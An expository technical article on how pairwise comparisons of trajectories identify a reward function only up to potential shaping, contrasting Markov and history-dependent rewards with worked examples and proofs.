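# How Markov and finite-memory assumptions narrow what trajectory comparisons leave undetermined about a reward function

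## Rewards, returns and pairwise comparisons of trajectories

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment (such as a video game, a simulated robot body or a conversation), receives a number called the reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Someone has to write the rule that produces these numbers, called the reward function, but for many tasks nobody knows how. Reward learning is the attempt to infer this function from human judgements. A popular kind of judgement is the comparison, in which a person, called the labeller, picks the better of two stretches of behaviour.

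*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long. They typically took three to five seconds per pair and spent between thirty minutes and five hours on an experiment. The researchers fitted a neural network to these choices so that preferred clips tended to get higher total reward, and trained the agent on the network's output. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

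Their network was one of many reward functions that would have matched the same choices. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which reward functions remain possible given unlimited comparisons, or unlimited data of several other kinds. The answer depends on which inputs the reward function is allowed to have.

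### Decision processes and histories

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. It also has a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier events don't affect the probability of what comes next. A transition is one step from state $s$ by action $a$ to state $s'$, and a trajectory is a chain of transitions. An episode ends when it reaches a terminal state. Skalse and colleagues let a terminal state lead back to itself forever at zero reward, so that a finished episode still counts as an infinite trajectory. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions.

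The history at step $t$ is $h_t = (s_0, a_0, s_1, \ldots, s_t)$. A Markov reward has the form $R(s, a, s')$, so a given transition has the same reward regardless of when it occurs or what history precedes it. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that most of the literature assumes a Markov reward, but that in general the reward will need to be non-Markovian. He gives the example of an agent in the video game Minecraft that is instructed to do something like shear a sheep for its wool. It can be hard to tell from a single state or transition whether the agent has done it.

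A history-dependent reward, $r(h_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, may depend on everything that happened before the step. Such a reward does not require the state transitions to depend on the history. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) defines a process that is identical to a Markov decision process except that the reward is a function of the whole sequence of states so far. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lets the next observation depend on the history.

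Reward models used in practice often fall somewhere in between. Christiano and colleagues wrote their reward as a function of the current observation and action, but for the Atari games they used the preceding four observations. They mentioned a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, as the way to handle rewards that depend on the whole sequence.

### Return, and an example with four trajectories

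The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, in which later rewards count for less if γ is below 1:

$$G(\zeta) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

For a history-dependent reward, $r(h_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ replaces $R$. Discounting keeps the sum finite when an episode never ends, and it gives more weight to earlier rewards. Murphy calculates that at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86. If every episode has a known, finite length, γ can be 1. Christiano and colleagues also did not discount rewards within their clips. They point out that this can be read as assuming the labeller does not care when in the clip things happen.

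Here is an environment small enough to work through by hand. From the start, the agent goes to A or to B. Both lead to M, and from M the agent leaves by exit x or by exit y, which ends the episode. There is no chance involved and no discounting. Going from the start to A earns 2 and going to B earns 0. The step from A to M earns 1, the step from B to M earns 0, exit x earns 2 and exit y earns 0. That makes four complete trajectories:

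| Trajectory | Rewards in order | Return |
|---|---|---|
| AX (through A, exit x) | 2, 1, 2 | 5 |
| AY (through A, exit y) | 2, 1, 0 | 3 |
| BX (through B, exit x) | 0, 0, 2 | 2 |
| BY (through B, exit y) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

This reward is Markov because exit x earns 2 however the agent reached M. If x earned 2 only after A, the reward would be history-dependent, because the same transition out of M would earn different rewards depending on the agent's earlier path.

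### From choices to differences in return

People are not perfectly consistent, so a model of their choices has to deal in probabilities. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, still describe as the most common. In the version for trajectories, the labeller prefers $\zeta_1$ to $\zeta_2$ with probability

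$$P(\zeta_1 \succ \zeta_2) = \frac{\exp(\beta G(\zeta_1))}{\exp(\beta G(\zeta_1)) + \exp(\beta G(\zeta_2))} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(G(\zeta_1) - G(\zeta_2)))}.$$

Choices that follow this formula are called Boltzmann comparisons. The inverse temperature, β, sets how reliable the labeller is. At β = 0 the labeller picks either trajectory with equal probability, and for very large β the labeller almost always picks the one with the higher return. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

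When β = 1 in the example, the labeller prefers AX to AY (a gap of 2) with probability 0.88, AX to BX (a gap of 3) with probability 0.95, and AY to BX (a gap of 1) with probability 0.73.

One can also run the formula backwards. Solving for the gap gives

$$G(\zeta_1) - G(\zeta_2) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{P(\zeta_1 \succ \zeta_2)}{1 - P(\zeta_1 \succ \zeta_2)}.$$

If a labeller compares the same pair many times, the share of choices that go to $\zeta_1$ approaches $P$. For AX against AY, the odds approach about 7.4 to 1, the natural logarithm of which is 2, the difference in return. Unlimited data and a known β therefore determine every such difference exactly, but they determine nothing else, because $P$ depends on the two returns only through their difference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same point about the reward models that developers use to train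 language models, where adding the same constant to every score does not change any preference probability.

Call a difference between two returns a contrast. The example has six pairs of trajectories but only three independent contrasts, since the others follow by addition. (AX is 2 above AY and AY is 3 above BY, so AX has to be 5 above BY.)

Unlimited comparisons are a strong assumption, though. Shown AX and BY, the labeller picks BY only about once in 150 times, so measuring that gap of 5 directly would take a great many showings. The method also works only because the labeller errs less often as the gap widens, so that the error rate measures the gap. Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise do not have this property. A labeller who never erred would reveal only which return was higher. If β is unknown, the contrasts can be recovered only up to an unknown positive factor.

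The formula also does not cover a labeller who cannot choose between two trajectories. Christiano and colleagues let people mark a pair as incomparable and excluded such pairs from the data. Drago and colleagues object that judging a pair incomparable can be rational, for instance when one drive is faster and the other is safer. Their model gives each trajectory several utilities instead of one return. Everything below assumes a single return.

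### Rewards that produce the same data

Skalse and colleagues define "matches the same choices" precisely. They treat a data source as a function $f$ that maps a reward function to the data the source would produce in the limit of infinite sampling. For Boltzmann comparisons, $f(R)$ lists the choice probability for each pair of trajectories. Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent for the source if $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, and all the reward functions equivalent to a given one make up its equivalence class. By the argument above, if β is known and the same for both reward functions, they are equivalent for Boltzmann comparisons of complete trajectories exactly when they agree on every contrast.

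A learning method that fits the data perfectly may still return any member of the class, and more data of the same kind will not identify the right one. Practitioners accept this limit and work within it. Christiano and colleagues normalized their learned reward to have zero mean and constant spread, which they thought especially fitting because comparisons do not determine the reward's position. *UBP2* (2026), which presents a method for learning efficiently from preferences, claims to recover only a proxy from the same class as the true reward.

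Identifying the reward only up to this class is often enough. If the reward is used only to compute a best policy, for example, the ambiguity is harmless as long as all members of the class have the same best policies. Skalse and colleagues use a second function $g$ for whatever one wants to compute from the reward. The data suffice if $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$ always implies $g(R_1) = g(R_2)$.

An equivalence class also depends on which functions count as reward functions. Skalse and colleagues admit only functions of the transition $(s, a, s')$, or Markov rewards. The definition also works for history-dependent rewards, but then there are more candidates, and the same data may fit more of them.

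### Potential shaping

The family of reward changes that matters most here came out of a practical problem. A chess program that earns 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else gets very little guidance during the game. One remedy, illustrated in Abel and Herrmann's (2025) lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning*, is to add intermediate rewards, such as 0.1 for capturing a pawn and 0.5 for capturing a queen. Such additions can change which behaviour is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected the bonus on every lap.

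Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the additions that are safe. Pick any function Φ of the state, the potential, with the value zero at terminal states, and replace the reward by

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is potential shaping. The potential is like a height, in that the agent gains extra reward for going up and loses the same amount for going down. Without discounting, a closed loop therefore adds no reward, which solves the problem with the bicycle. Ng and colleagues proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward may lead to a worse policy, except multiplying it by a positive number.

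For comparisons, what counts is the effect on the return. Add up the extra terms along a trajectory from $s_0$ to $s_n$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every state in the middle turns up twice, once with a plus sign as the end of a step and once with a minus sign as the beginning of the next. Both terms carry the same power of γ, so they cancel, and the sum folds up like a telescope. If the trajectory ends in a terminal state, $\Phi(s_n)$ is zero and what remains is $G' = G - \Phi(s_0)$. (If it never ends, $\gamma^n$ shrinks to zero and the result is the same, provided γ is below 1 and the number of states is finite.)

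The returns of all trajectories from the same starting state therefore shift by the same amount, so the contrasts between them do not change. If an environment has several starting states, the potential must have the same value at all of them to also preserve contrasts between trajectories that start in different states. Skalse and colleagues call such a potential k-initial, where k is the common value.

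In the example, let the potential be −2 at A, −3 at M and zero everywhere else. The rewards change a good deal:

| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to A | 2 | 0 |
| Start to B | 0 | 0 |
| A to M | 1 | 0 |
| B to M | 0 | −3 |
| Exit x | 2 | 5 |
| Exit y | 0 | 3 |

The returns are still 5, 3, 2 and 0, but a reader who took each column as an account of what the labeller values would draw different conclusions from the two. The original reward gives a bonus for going through A. The shaped reward gives nothing on the way through A until the exit, and it penalises the step from B to M. No number of comparisons between complete trajectories can distinguish the two rewards. This would still be true if the potential at the start were 4 instead of 0, because that change subtracts 4 from all four returns and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

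Shaping by a k-initial potential therefore always keeps a reward in its equivalence class. What else can vary within the class, and how does this depend on whether the reward may use the whole history, a limited memory of it, or only the current transition? What can be learned from a reward fitted under one of these assumptions if the assumption is false?

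## What comparisons leave undetermined when reward depends on the whole history

If the reward for a step may depend on everything that happened earlier in the episode, comparisons between complete trajectories determine each trajectory's return up to one constant shared by all trajectories. They do not determine how that return is divided among the steps. Skalse and colleagues proved the corresponding result for Markov rewards. Their argument extends to histories with small changes, but they did not write out that version, so the identity for histories, the counts and the worked numbers below rely on the derivations given here.

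The opening step is theirs and needs no change. With β known, two rewards $r$ and $r'$ produce the same Boltzmann comparisons exactly when they agree on every contrast. In terms of their returns $G$ and $G'$, this means that for some constant $k$,

$$G'(\xi) = G(\xi) - k \quad \text{for every complete trajectory } \xi.$$

Only the totals enter into this, so it makes no difference whether the rewards behind them are Markov.

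### Any two rewards differ by a history potential

Take a history $h$ in which the agent has made $n$ steps. Write $G(h)$ for the discounted reward it has collected so far under $r$, and $G'(h)$ for the same under $r'$. Now define

$$\Phi(h) = \frac{k - G(h) + G'(h)}{\gamma^n}.$$

This is a history potential, meaning a potential whose value may depend on the whole history and not only on the current state. (It needs γ above 0.) Let the next step, by action $a$ to state $s'$, extend $h$ to $h^+$. That step adds $\gamma^n r$ to the first total and $\gamma^n r'$ to the second, so

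$$\gamma\,\Phi(h^+) - \Phi(h) = \frac{\left(G'(h^+) - G'(h)\right) - \left(G(h^+) - G(h)\right)}{\gamma^n} = r'(h, a, s') - r(h, a, s').$$

So $r'$ is $r$ plus potential shaping by Φ. The derivation works for any two rewards, so a history potential can turn one into the other even if they belong to two people who want opposite things.

Only the potential's values at the two ends of the episode matter, then. At the start the agent has collected no reward, so Φ equals $k$. At the end of a complete trajectory, Φ is zero exactly when $G' = G - k$, which is the condition for identical comparisons. Two history-dependent rewards are therefore indistinguishable if and only if the potential between them is $k$ at every starting state and zero at the end of every complete trajectory. The potential can have any value at the histories in between.

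Skalse and colleagues use the same expression in their proof, but they also have to show that every path to a given state yields the same value. That step is unnecessary when reward depends on the whole history, because no two paths share a history.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar identity using future rewards. If $U_t$ is the discounted sum of rewards from step $t$ onward, the reward at step $t$ is $U_t - \gamma U_{t+1}$, which is a potential difference with potential $-U_t$. This potential depends on what the agent will do later, whereas Φ above depends only on what it has already done. In both cases, any reward can be written as a potential difference, so whether adding one is harmless depends on the potential's values at the start and end of the episode.

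For episodes that never end, the condition at the end is replaced by the requirement that $\gamma^n \Phi(h_n)$ converges to zero along every trajectory. A history potential might fail this requirement even when γ is below 1, unlike a potential over finitely many states, because there are infinitely many histories and its values can grow without limit.

### Eight rewards, three contrasts

In the example where the agent goes through A or B to M and leaves by exit x or y, a history-dependent reward consists of eight numbers: one for going to A, one for going to B, one for each of the two steps to M, and four for the exits, because exit x after A and exit x after B can now have different rewards. Comparisons supply three independent contrasts, which leaves five free directions, one for each unfinished history (the start, A, B, M after A, and M after B).

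Without discounting, raising the potential by 1 at M after A adds 1 to the step that leads there and subtracts 1 from each of the two exits that follow, so the returns of AX and AY stay the same. Raising the potential by 1 at the start lowers all four returns by 1, as it does with a state potential.

The count works the same way in any finite environment with a single starting state. Each history except the start results from exactly one step, so with $N$ unfinished histories and $L$ complete trajectories there are $N + L - 1$ step rewards. Comparisons supply $L - 1$ contrasts, which leaves $N$ free directions. If an agent makes ten choices in a row between two actions, with no chance involved, there are 2,046 step rewards, 1,023 contrasts and 1,023 free directions. Steps without a choice, such as those from A and B to M in the example, increase the proportion of free directions because each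 adds a reward but no new trajectory.

The comparisons still determine some facts about single steps. AX and AY are the same until the exit, and the reward for a step cannot depend on what happens after it, so in every reward of the class exit x after A must earn exactly 2 more than exit y after A. The gap of 3 between AX and BX, however, can appear anywhere after the start.

Other assumptions can also narrow the class. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* assumes that no single reward exceeds some bound in size. In the example, a known bound of 4 would rule out a reward of 5 at the exit but still leave a range of possible values in all five directions.

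### Paying everything at the exit

Here are three rewards for the example that no comparison of complete trajectories can tell apart:

| Step | Original | All at the exit | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to A | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Start to B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A to M | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B to M | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exit x after A | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Exit y after A | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Exit x after B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
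| Exit y after B | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The variant in the middle gives no reward until the exit, where it gives the whole return. With $k = 0$ and γ = 1, its potential Φ is the reward collected so far under the variant minus the reward collected so far under the original. Before the exit, Φ is therefore minus the original's running total: 0 at the start, −2 at A, 0 at B, −3 at M after A and 0 at M after B. Shaping then changes the reward for exit x from 2 to 2 + 0 − (−3) = 5 after A, and leaves it at 2 after B.

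The potential at M must take two different values here, so it cannot be a function of the current state alone. The shaped reward in the previous section also gave 5 for exit x, but it did so after B as well, and offset this by subtracting 3 on the step from B to M.

With discounting, the late reward has to be larger to give the same return. At γ = 0.9, the original return of AX is 4.52. The exit is the third step, so a single reward there would have to be about 5.58.

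Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, studied this freedom because agents learn slowly when the reward for an action arrives long after the action. They define a process in which transitions and policy are Markov but the reward need not be. Two such processes that differ only in their rewards are "strictly return-equivalent" if every episode has the same expected return in both. This is the equivalence class above with $k = 0$. They also give a general method for moving all reward to the end. The method adds the running total of reward to the state, so the agent in the example would arrive at M with a total of either 3 or 0, and the final reward depends only on this enlarged state and the action.

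They are mainly interested in the opposite, spreading a reward paid at the end over the steps so that the expected future reward is always zero. For a given policy, each step then earns the amount by which it changes the expected return. The last column of the table shows these rewards for an agent that makes both choices by tossing a fair coin. Going to A leads to a return of 5 or 3, so it earns the average, 4. Moving on to M doesn't change the expected return, so it earns 0. Exit x then raises the expected return by 1, and exit y lowers it by 1.

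The result is Markov in this small case, but Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that in general it cannot be. They also show that ordinary potential shaping is a special case of redistribution if the terms at the start and end are zero. The identity for histories implies the converse, that every redistribution is potential shaping if the potential may depend on the history.

### Potentials that depend on the previous action

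A potential can go beyond the current state without using the whole history. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied potentials over pairs of state and action, as a way to give an agent advice about what to do. Their "look-back" version adds

$$\Phi(s_t, a_t) - \gamma^{-1}\,\Phi(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

to the reward at step $t$. This is a history potential in disguise. Let $\Psi(h_t) = \gamma^{-1}\Phi(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, with the value zero at the start, and the added amount is exactly $\gamma\,\Psi(h_{t+1}) - \Psi(h_t)$.

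In the example, the previous state shows whether the agent came to M through A, so the variant that gives reward at the exit is a case of look-back advice. Its Φ is −2 for going to A, −3 for moving from A to M, and zero for everything else.

In an appendix, Skalse and colleagues remark that dropping the Markov assumption broadens the space of reward functions and introduces new invariances. They give the transformations of Wiewiora and colleagues as an example but do not take the point further.

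Comparisons can detect some advice of this kind, however. The "look-ahead" version adds $\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t, a_t)$, which depends on an action that the agent has yet to choose. Even if Φ is zero at the end, these terms contribute $-\Phi(s_0, a_0)$ to a trajectory's return, and this varies with the first action. If Φ is 3 for going to A and zero otherwise, the returns of AX and AY drop from 5 and 3 to 2 and 0, the same as those of BX and BY, so comparisons would reveal the change. Forbes and colleagues note that look-ahead advice preserves the best policy only if the algorithm adds the potential back to its estimates of each action's value.

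### Why the best policy stays the same

With a single return, all the rewards in this large class rank policies the same way, so they agree on which policies are best. A policy's expected return is an average over complete trajectories, and switching between rewards in the class shifts every return in that average by the same $k$. The ranking therefore stays the same even for policies that choose actions based on the whole history. For their model with several utilities, Drago and colleagues also first find which rewards produce the same comparisons, then ask which guarantees hold for all of them.

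The same holds for decisions in the middle of an episode. Under the variant, the expected reward still to come after a history $h$ is its value under the original reward minus $\Phi(h)$. This shift is the same for every action available at $h$. At M after A, the exits are worth 2 and 0 under the original reward and 5 and 3 under the variant, so exit x is better by 2 under both.

Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for potentials over the history of visited states. Their potential rises each time the agent reaches one of a series of subgoals chosen by people. It depends on the history because the current state does not show which subgoals the agent has already reached. Their proof sums over an infinite episode. If the episode ends, the potential has to drop to zero at the last step, or trajectories that passed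 more subgoals will get a higher return.

Designers of shaping rewards have to impose that condition themselves. Forbes and colleagues credit Grzes (2017) with the standard fix, which sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode. They generalise it by showing that a potential over any variables is safe if, at every step, the expected sum of the start and end terms does not depend on the action chosen at that step. In reward learning, the condition follows from the comparisons, because a potential that affected complete trajectories differently would change the choice probabilities.

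Calling a reward "potential-based" thus doesn't guarantee that it preserves the optimal policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way in 2015 to convert any Markov reward into a potential that depends on state, action and time, and that Behboudian and colleagues later showed the conversion can change the optimal policy. According to Forbes and colleagues, the first action stays optimal but later ones may not.

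Equivalent rewards can still differ greatly in how quickly an agent learns from them. Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict an episode's return at every step, and used the changes in its prediction as rewards. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, their agent learned far faster than the standard methods, and its advantage grew with the delay. The gain was more modest on 52 Atari games, where the agent learned faster than the baseline on 32 and slower on 20, and had the higher final score on 29.

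Forbes and colleagues describe how dividing the return badly among time steps can mislead an agent early in training. Their method gives the agent bonuses for exploring and subtracts their total at the last step, so the return is unchanged. An agent trained this way may at first learn that places it visits late in the episode are bad and places it visits early are good, and then have to unlearn this. They reduce the problem by subtracting the average bonus from each bonus. A reward fitted to comparisons may have the same kind of defect, which the comparisons would not reveal.

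### Histories that nobody compared

The argument about policies holds only if we know the return of every trajectory that a policy might produce. Suppose that the labeller compares AX, AY and BX with one another but never sees BY. None of the comparisons then involves the reward for exit y after B, so its fitted value could be 100. The policy that maximises the fitted reward would then go to B and leave by exit y, even though the labeller would rank BY last of the four trajectories. In terms of potentials, Φ must now be zero at the end of three trajectories instead of four, so the number of free directions rises from five to six.

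Every transition in BY appears in the data, since BX contains the steps from the start to B and from B to M, and AY contains exit y. This would be enough to work out the missing return if the reward were Markov, but a history-dependent reward may assign exit y a value after B that is unrelated to its value after A. For Markov rewards, Skalse and colleagues find that unlimited comparisons of all possible trajectories leave the reward arbitrary only on transitions that the agent can never reach. When reward depends on history, it is arbitrary on every continuation that the labeller has not seen, even if each transition in that continuation appears in other trajectories the labeller has compared.

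In most environments, a labeller cannot compare every trajectory. Contractors in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison, or roughly 700 to 1,200 comparisons an hour. Ten successive choices between two actions produce 1,024 trajectories, and the labeller would have to judge each one many times to reveal a probability. Twenty such choices produce more than a million. A network fitted to a small share of the trajectories will still assign rewards to the rest, but those rewards will depend on how the network generalises. Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a reward learned in one environment and used in another where the agent can reach very different states.

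## How the Markov assumption reduces the ambiguity to state potentials

If two history-dependent rewards produce the same comparisons, they differ by a history potential, which can have a different value at every history. If both rewards are Markov, the potential must have the same value at all histories that end in the same state, so it depends only on the state. Skalse and colleagues prove this in Lemma B.3, and their theorems on returns and comparisons follow from it in a few lines.

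The lemma is about two Markov rewards, $R$ and $R'$, in the same environment. A transition $(s, a, s')$ is possible if action $a$ in state $s$ has some chance of leading to $s'$. A state or transition is reachable if it lies on some chain of possible transitions that begins in a starting state. According to the lemma, the condition

$$G'(\xi) = G(\xi) - k \quad \text{for every possible trajectory } \xi \text{ from a starting state}$$

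holds if and only if one can get $R'$ from $R$ by shaping with a k-initial potential (one that equals $k$ at every starting state) and changing the rewards of unreachable transitions in any way at all.

### The proof, step by step

One direction holds because shaping lowers the return of every complete trajectory by $k$, the potential at its starting state, and no complete trajectory contains an unreachable transition.

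For the other direction, suppose that the returns differ by $k$ throughout. Pick a reachable state $s$ and take two pieces of trajectory: a beginning $\zeta$, which leads from a starting state to $s$ in $n$ steps, and a continuation $\xi$, which starts in $s$ and runs to the end of the episode. Joined together, they form a complete trajectory. Because the reward is Markov, its return splits into two parts:

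$$G(\zeta + \xi) = G(\zeta) + \gamma^n G(\xi).$$

The return under $R'$ splits in the same way, and by assumption the two returns of the joined trajectory differ by $k$. Solving for the gap between the two returns of the continuation gives

$$G(\xi) - G'(\xi) = \frac{k - G(\zeta) + G'(\zeta)}{\gamma^n}.$$

The left side depends only on the continuation, and the right side only on the beginning. Changing the continuation leaves the right side unchanged, so the left side must be the same for every continuation from $s$. Likewise, changing the beginning leaves the left side unchanged, so the right side must be the same for every way of reaching $s$, regardless of the route or number of steps. Both sides therefore equal a number that depends only on $s$, the potential $\Phi(s)$.

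At a starting state the beginning can be empty, so the right side is $k$. At a terminal state all later rewards are zero under both functions, so the gap is zero, as the definition of a potential requires.

It remains to check that shaping with this potential really turns $R$ into $R'$. Take a reachable transition $(s, a, s')$ and any continuation $\xi'$ from $s'$, and let $\xi$ be the transition followed by $\xi'$. Then

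$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\left(G(\xi') - G'(\xi')\right) - \left(G(\xi) - G'(\xi)\right).$$

Since $G(\xi) = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,G(\xi')$, everything that involves $R$ cancels. What remains is $G'(\xi) - \gamma\,G'(\xi')$, which is $R'(s,a,s')$.

### Where the proof fails for history-dependent rewards

The proof uses the Markov assumption when it splits the return. There, $G(\xi)$ is the return of the continuation by itself, as if the episode had begun in $s$. If reward can depend on the history, the rewards after $s$ may depend on the beginning, and the correct formula is

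$$G(\zeta + \xi) = G(\zeta) + \gamma^n G(\xi \mid \zeta),$$

where $G(\xi \mid \zeta)$ is the return of the continuation given that $\zeta$ came before it. The next step still works, but $\zeta$ now appears on both sides of the result. Swapping the continuation leaves the gap unchanged, as before, but swapping the beginning may change it. The potential then belongs to the history $\zeta$, and two histories that end in the same state can have different potentials.

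One history-dependent reward is enough to cause this. The table applies the formula for the potential at M, with $k = 0$ and no discounting, to two rewards from the earlier sections, the Markov reward made by shaping and the history-dependent variant that gives all of its reward at the exit.

| | Through A | Through B |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward collected before M | 3 | 0 |
| Shaped reward collected before M | 0 | −3 |
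| Potential at M for the shaped reward | −3 | −3 |
| Variant's reward collected before M | 0 | 0 |
| Potential at M for the variant | −3 | 0 |

The shaped reward has the same potential at M on both routes. The variant would need two.

The proof uses only the difference between the two rewards, so it also works for two history-dependent rewards whose difference is Markov. For example, if both include the same bonus for leaving by exit x after A, the bonus cancels. The Markov assumption rules out pairs of rewards that depend on the past in different ways.

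### What returns and comparisons determine

Suppose first that someone reports the exact return of every possible trajectory from a starting state. Two rewards that fit these reports have identical returns, so $k$ is zero. Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.7 that exact returns determine a Markov reward up to shaping by a potential that is zero at every starting state, and arbitrary changes to the rewards on unreachable transitions.

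Theorem 3.9 gives the corresponding result for Boltzmann comparisons, which determine a Markov reward up to $k$-initial shaping and arbitrary rewards on unreachable transitions. Here $k$ can be any number, because the comparisons reveal only differences between returns. Knowing the exact returns would fix the value of $k$ but would not reduce the ambiguity any further.

Adding a starting state reduces the ambiguity. Suppose some episodes in the example begin at M, and the labeller compares these short episodes with full ones. Under the original reward, AX earns 3 more than an episode that starts at M and leaves by exit x. This new contrast forces the potential at M to equal the potential at the start.

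Unreachable transitions are either impossible, such as a step from A to B in the example, or possible but begin in a state the agent never reaches. If the environment also had a state C, with a step to M but no way in, the reward for that step could be any number without changing the comparisons.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version for trajectories that all start in one state. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, but these results apply to any data. They show in Proposition 89 that adding a constant to all these returns is the same as shaping the reward with a potential that equals minus the constant at that state. They count every sequence of states and actions as a trajectory, even if the environment can't produce it, so no transition is unreachable. If only possible trajectories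 count, the rewards of transitions unreachable from that state become arbitrary. Proposition 90 extends the result to returns multiplied by a positive factor, which matters when the data don't determine the scale.

A similar class appears when the data are an expert's behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends earlier results of this kind to continuous states and actions, where behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes on steps the expert takes with probability zero.

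### Six rewards, four potentials, two contrasts

In the example, a Markov reward consists of six numbers: two for the steps from the start, two for the steps to M and two for the exits. The potential can take any value at each of four states (the start, A, B and M), which gives four free directions. The comparisons must therefore determine the remaining two.

Exit x earns 2 more than exit y (the exit gap), and the two steps through A together earn 3 more than the two steps through B (the route gap). With a Markov reward, the gap between AX and AY must equal the gap between BX and BY, so the four trajectories supply two independent contrasts instead of the three they supplied when reward could depend on history.

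The Markov assumption also means that the route gap of 3 must arise before M, because both routes follow the same transitions after M. This excludes the variant that gives all the reward at the exit.

Other redistributions remain possible, including the one that Arjona-Medina and colleagues' method produced for this example. Its potential is 2 at A, 1 at B and 1 at M.

The same count works for larger environments. If there is one starting state and every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, the comparisons determine as many numbers as there are reachable transitions minus reachable non-terminal states. When an agent makes ten successive choices between two actions and passes through the same ten states whatever it chooses, a Markov reward has 20 numbers, with 10 free directions and 10 fixed contrasts. For a history-dependent reward the figures were 2,046, 1,023 and 1,023. Half of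 the directions are free in both cases, but under the Markov assumption ten contrasts determine the differences between all 1,024 returns.

### What the smaller class is good for

All the history-dependent rewards in the larger class have the same best policy in the environment where the labeller made the comparisons, so finding that policy does not require the smaller class. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) proves the same for partially observable environments. The smaller class helps when someone wants to use the reward for anything else.

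**Starting somewhere new.** Suppose that an episode begins at M. Every Markov reward in the class makes exit x better than exit y by 2, so the agent knows what to do. In the larger class, the history that consists only of M is one the labeller has never seen, and the rewards that follow it are arbitrary. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis with the same title as the article, notes that if two Markov rewards rank policies the same way for one distribution of starting states, they do so for all of them. (The original distribution must allow the agent to reach the states in question.)

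However, comparisons between trajectories with different starting points remain undetermined. Under the original reward, starting at M and leaving by exit x earns 2, while AX earns 5. Under the shaped reward, both earn 5. If the labeller only compares trajectories that begin at the usual start, those comparisons do not determine whether starting at M is as good as reaching it through A.

If the labeller has compared AX, AY and BX but never BY, we can infer BY's return from the Markov assumption. AX is 2 above AY because of the exit, so BX must also be 2 above BY. With ten successive choices, the labeller could compare one reference trajectory with ten others that each differ from it in one choice. If the labeller repeats these comparisons enough times to measure the ten gaps, those gaps also determine the differences between all the other trajectories.

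**Training an ordinary agent.** Many reinforcement learning algorithms store one estimate of future reward for each state and action, and update it using the estimates at the next state, which is called bootstrapping. Suppose such an algorithm trains on the variant that gives all the reward at the exit, and the agent arrives at M equally often from A and from B. Exit x then gives 5 half of the time and 2 the other half, so its estimate ends up around 3.5. The estimate for exit y ends up around 1.5. No earlier step gives any reward, so the estimates for going to A and going to B are both around 3.5. The algorithm therefore doesn't learn to prefer A, although the best return through A is higher by 3.

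The variant has the same best policy as the original reward, but this algorithm will not reliably find that policy when it learns from the variant. With any Markov reward in the class, the estimates at M do not depend on the route, so the algorithm avoids this problem. Another fix is to add a record of the past to the state, but *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* (2021) notes that such models grow quickly with the number of formulas that define the reward, and that long paths to a reward make bootstrapping and exploration harder.

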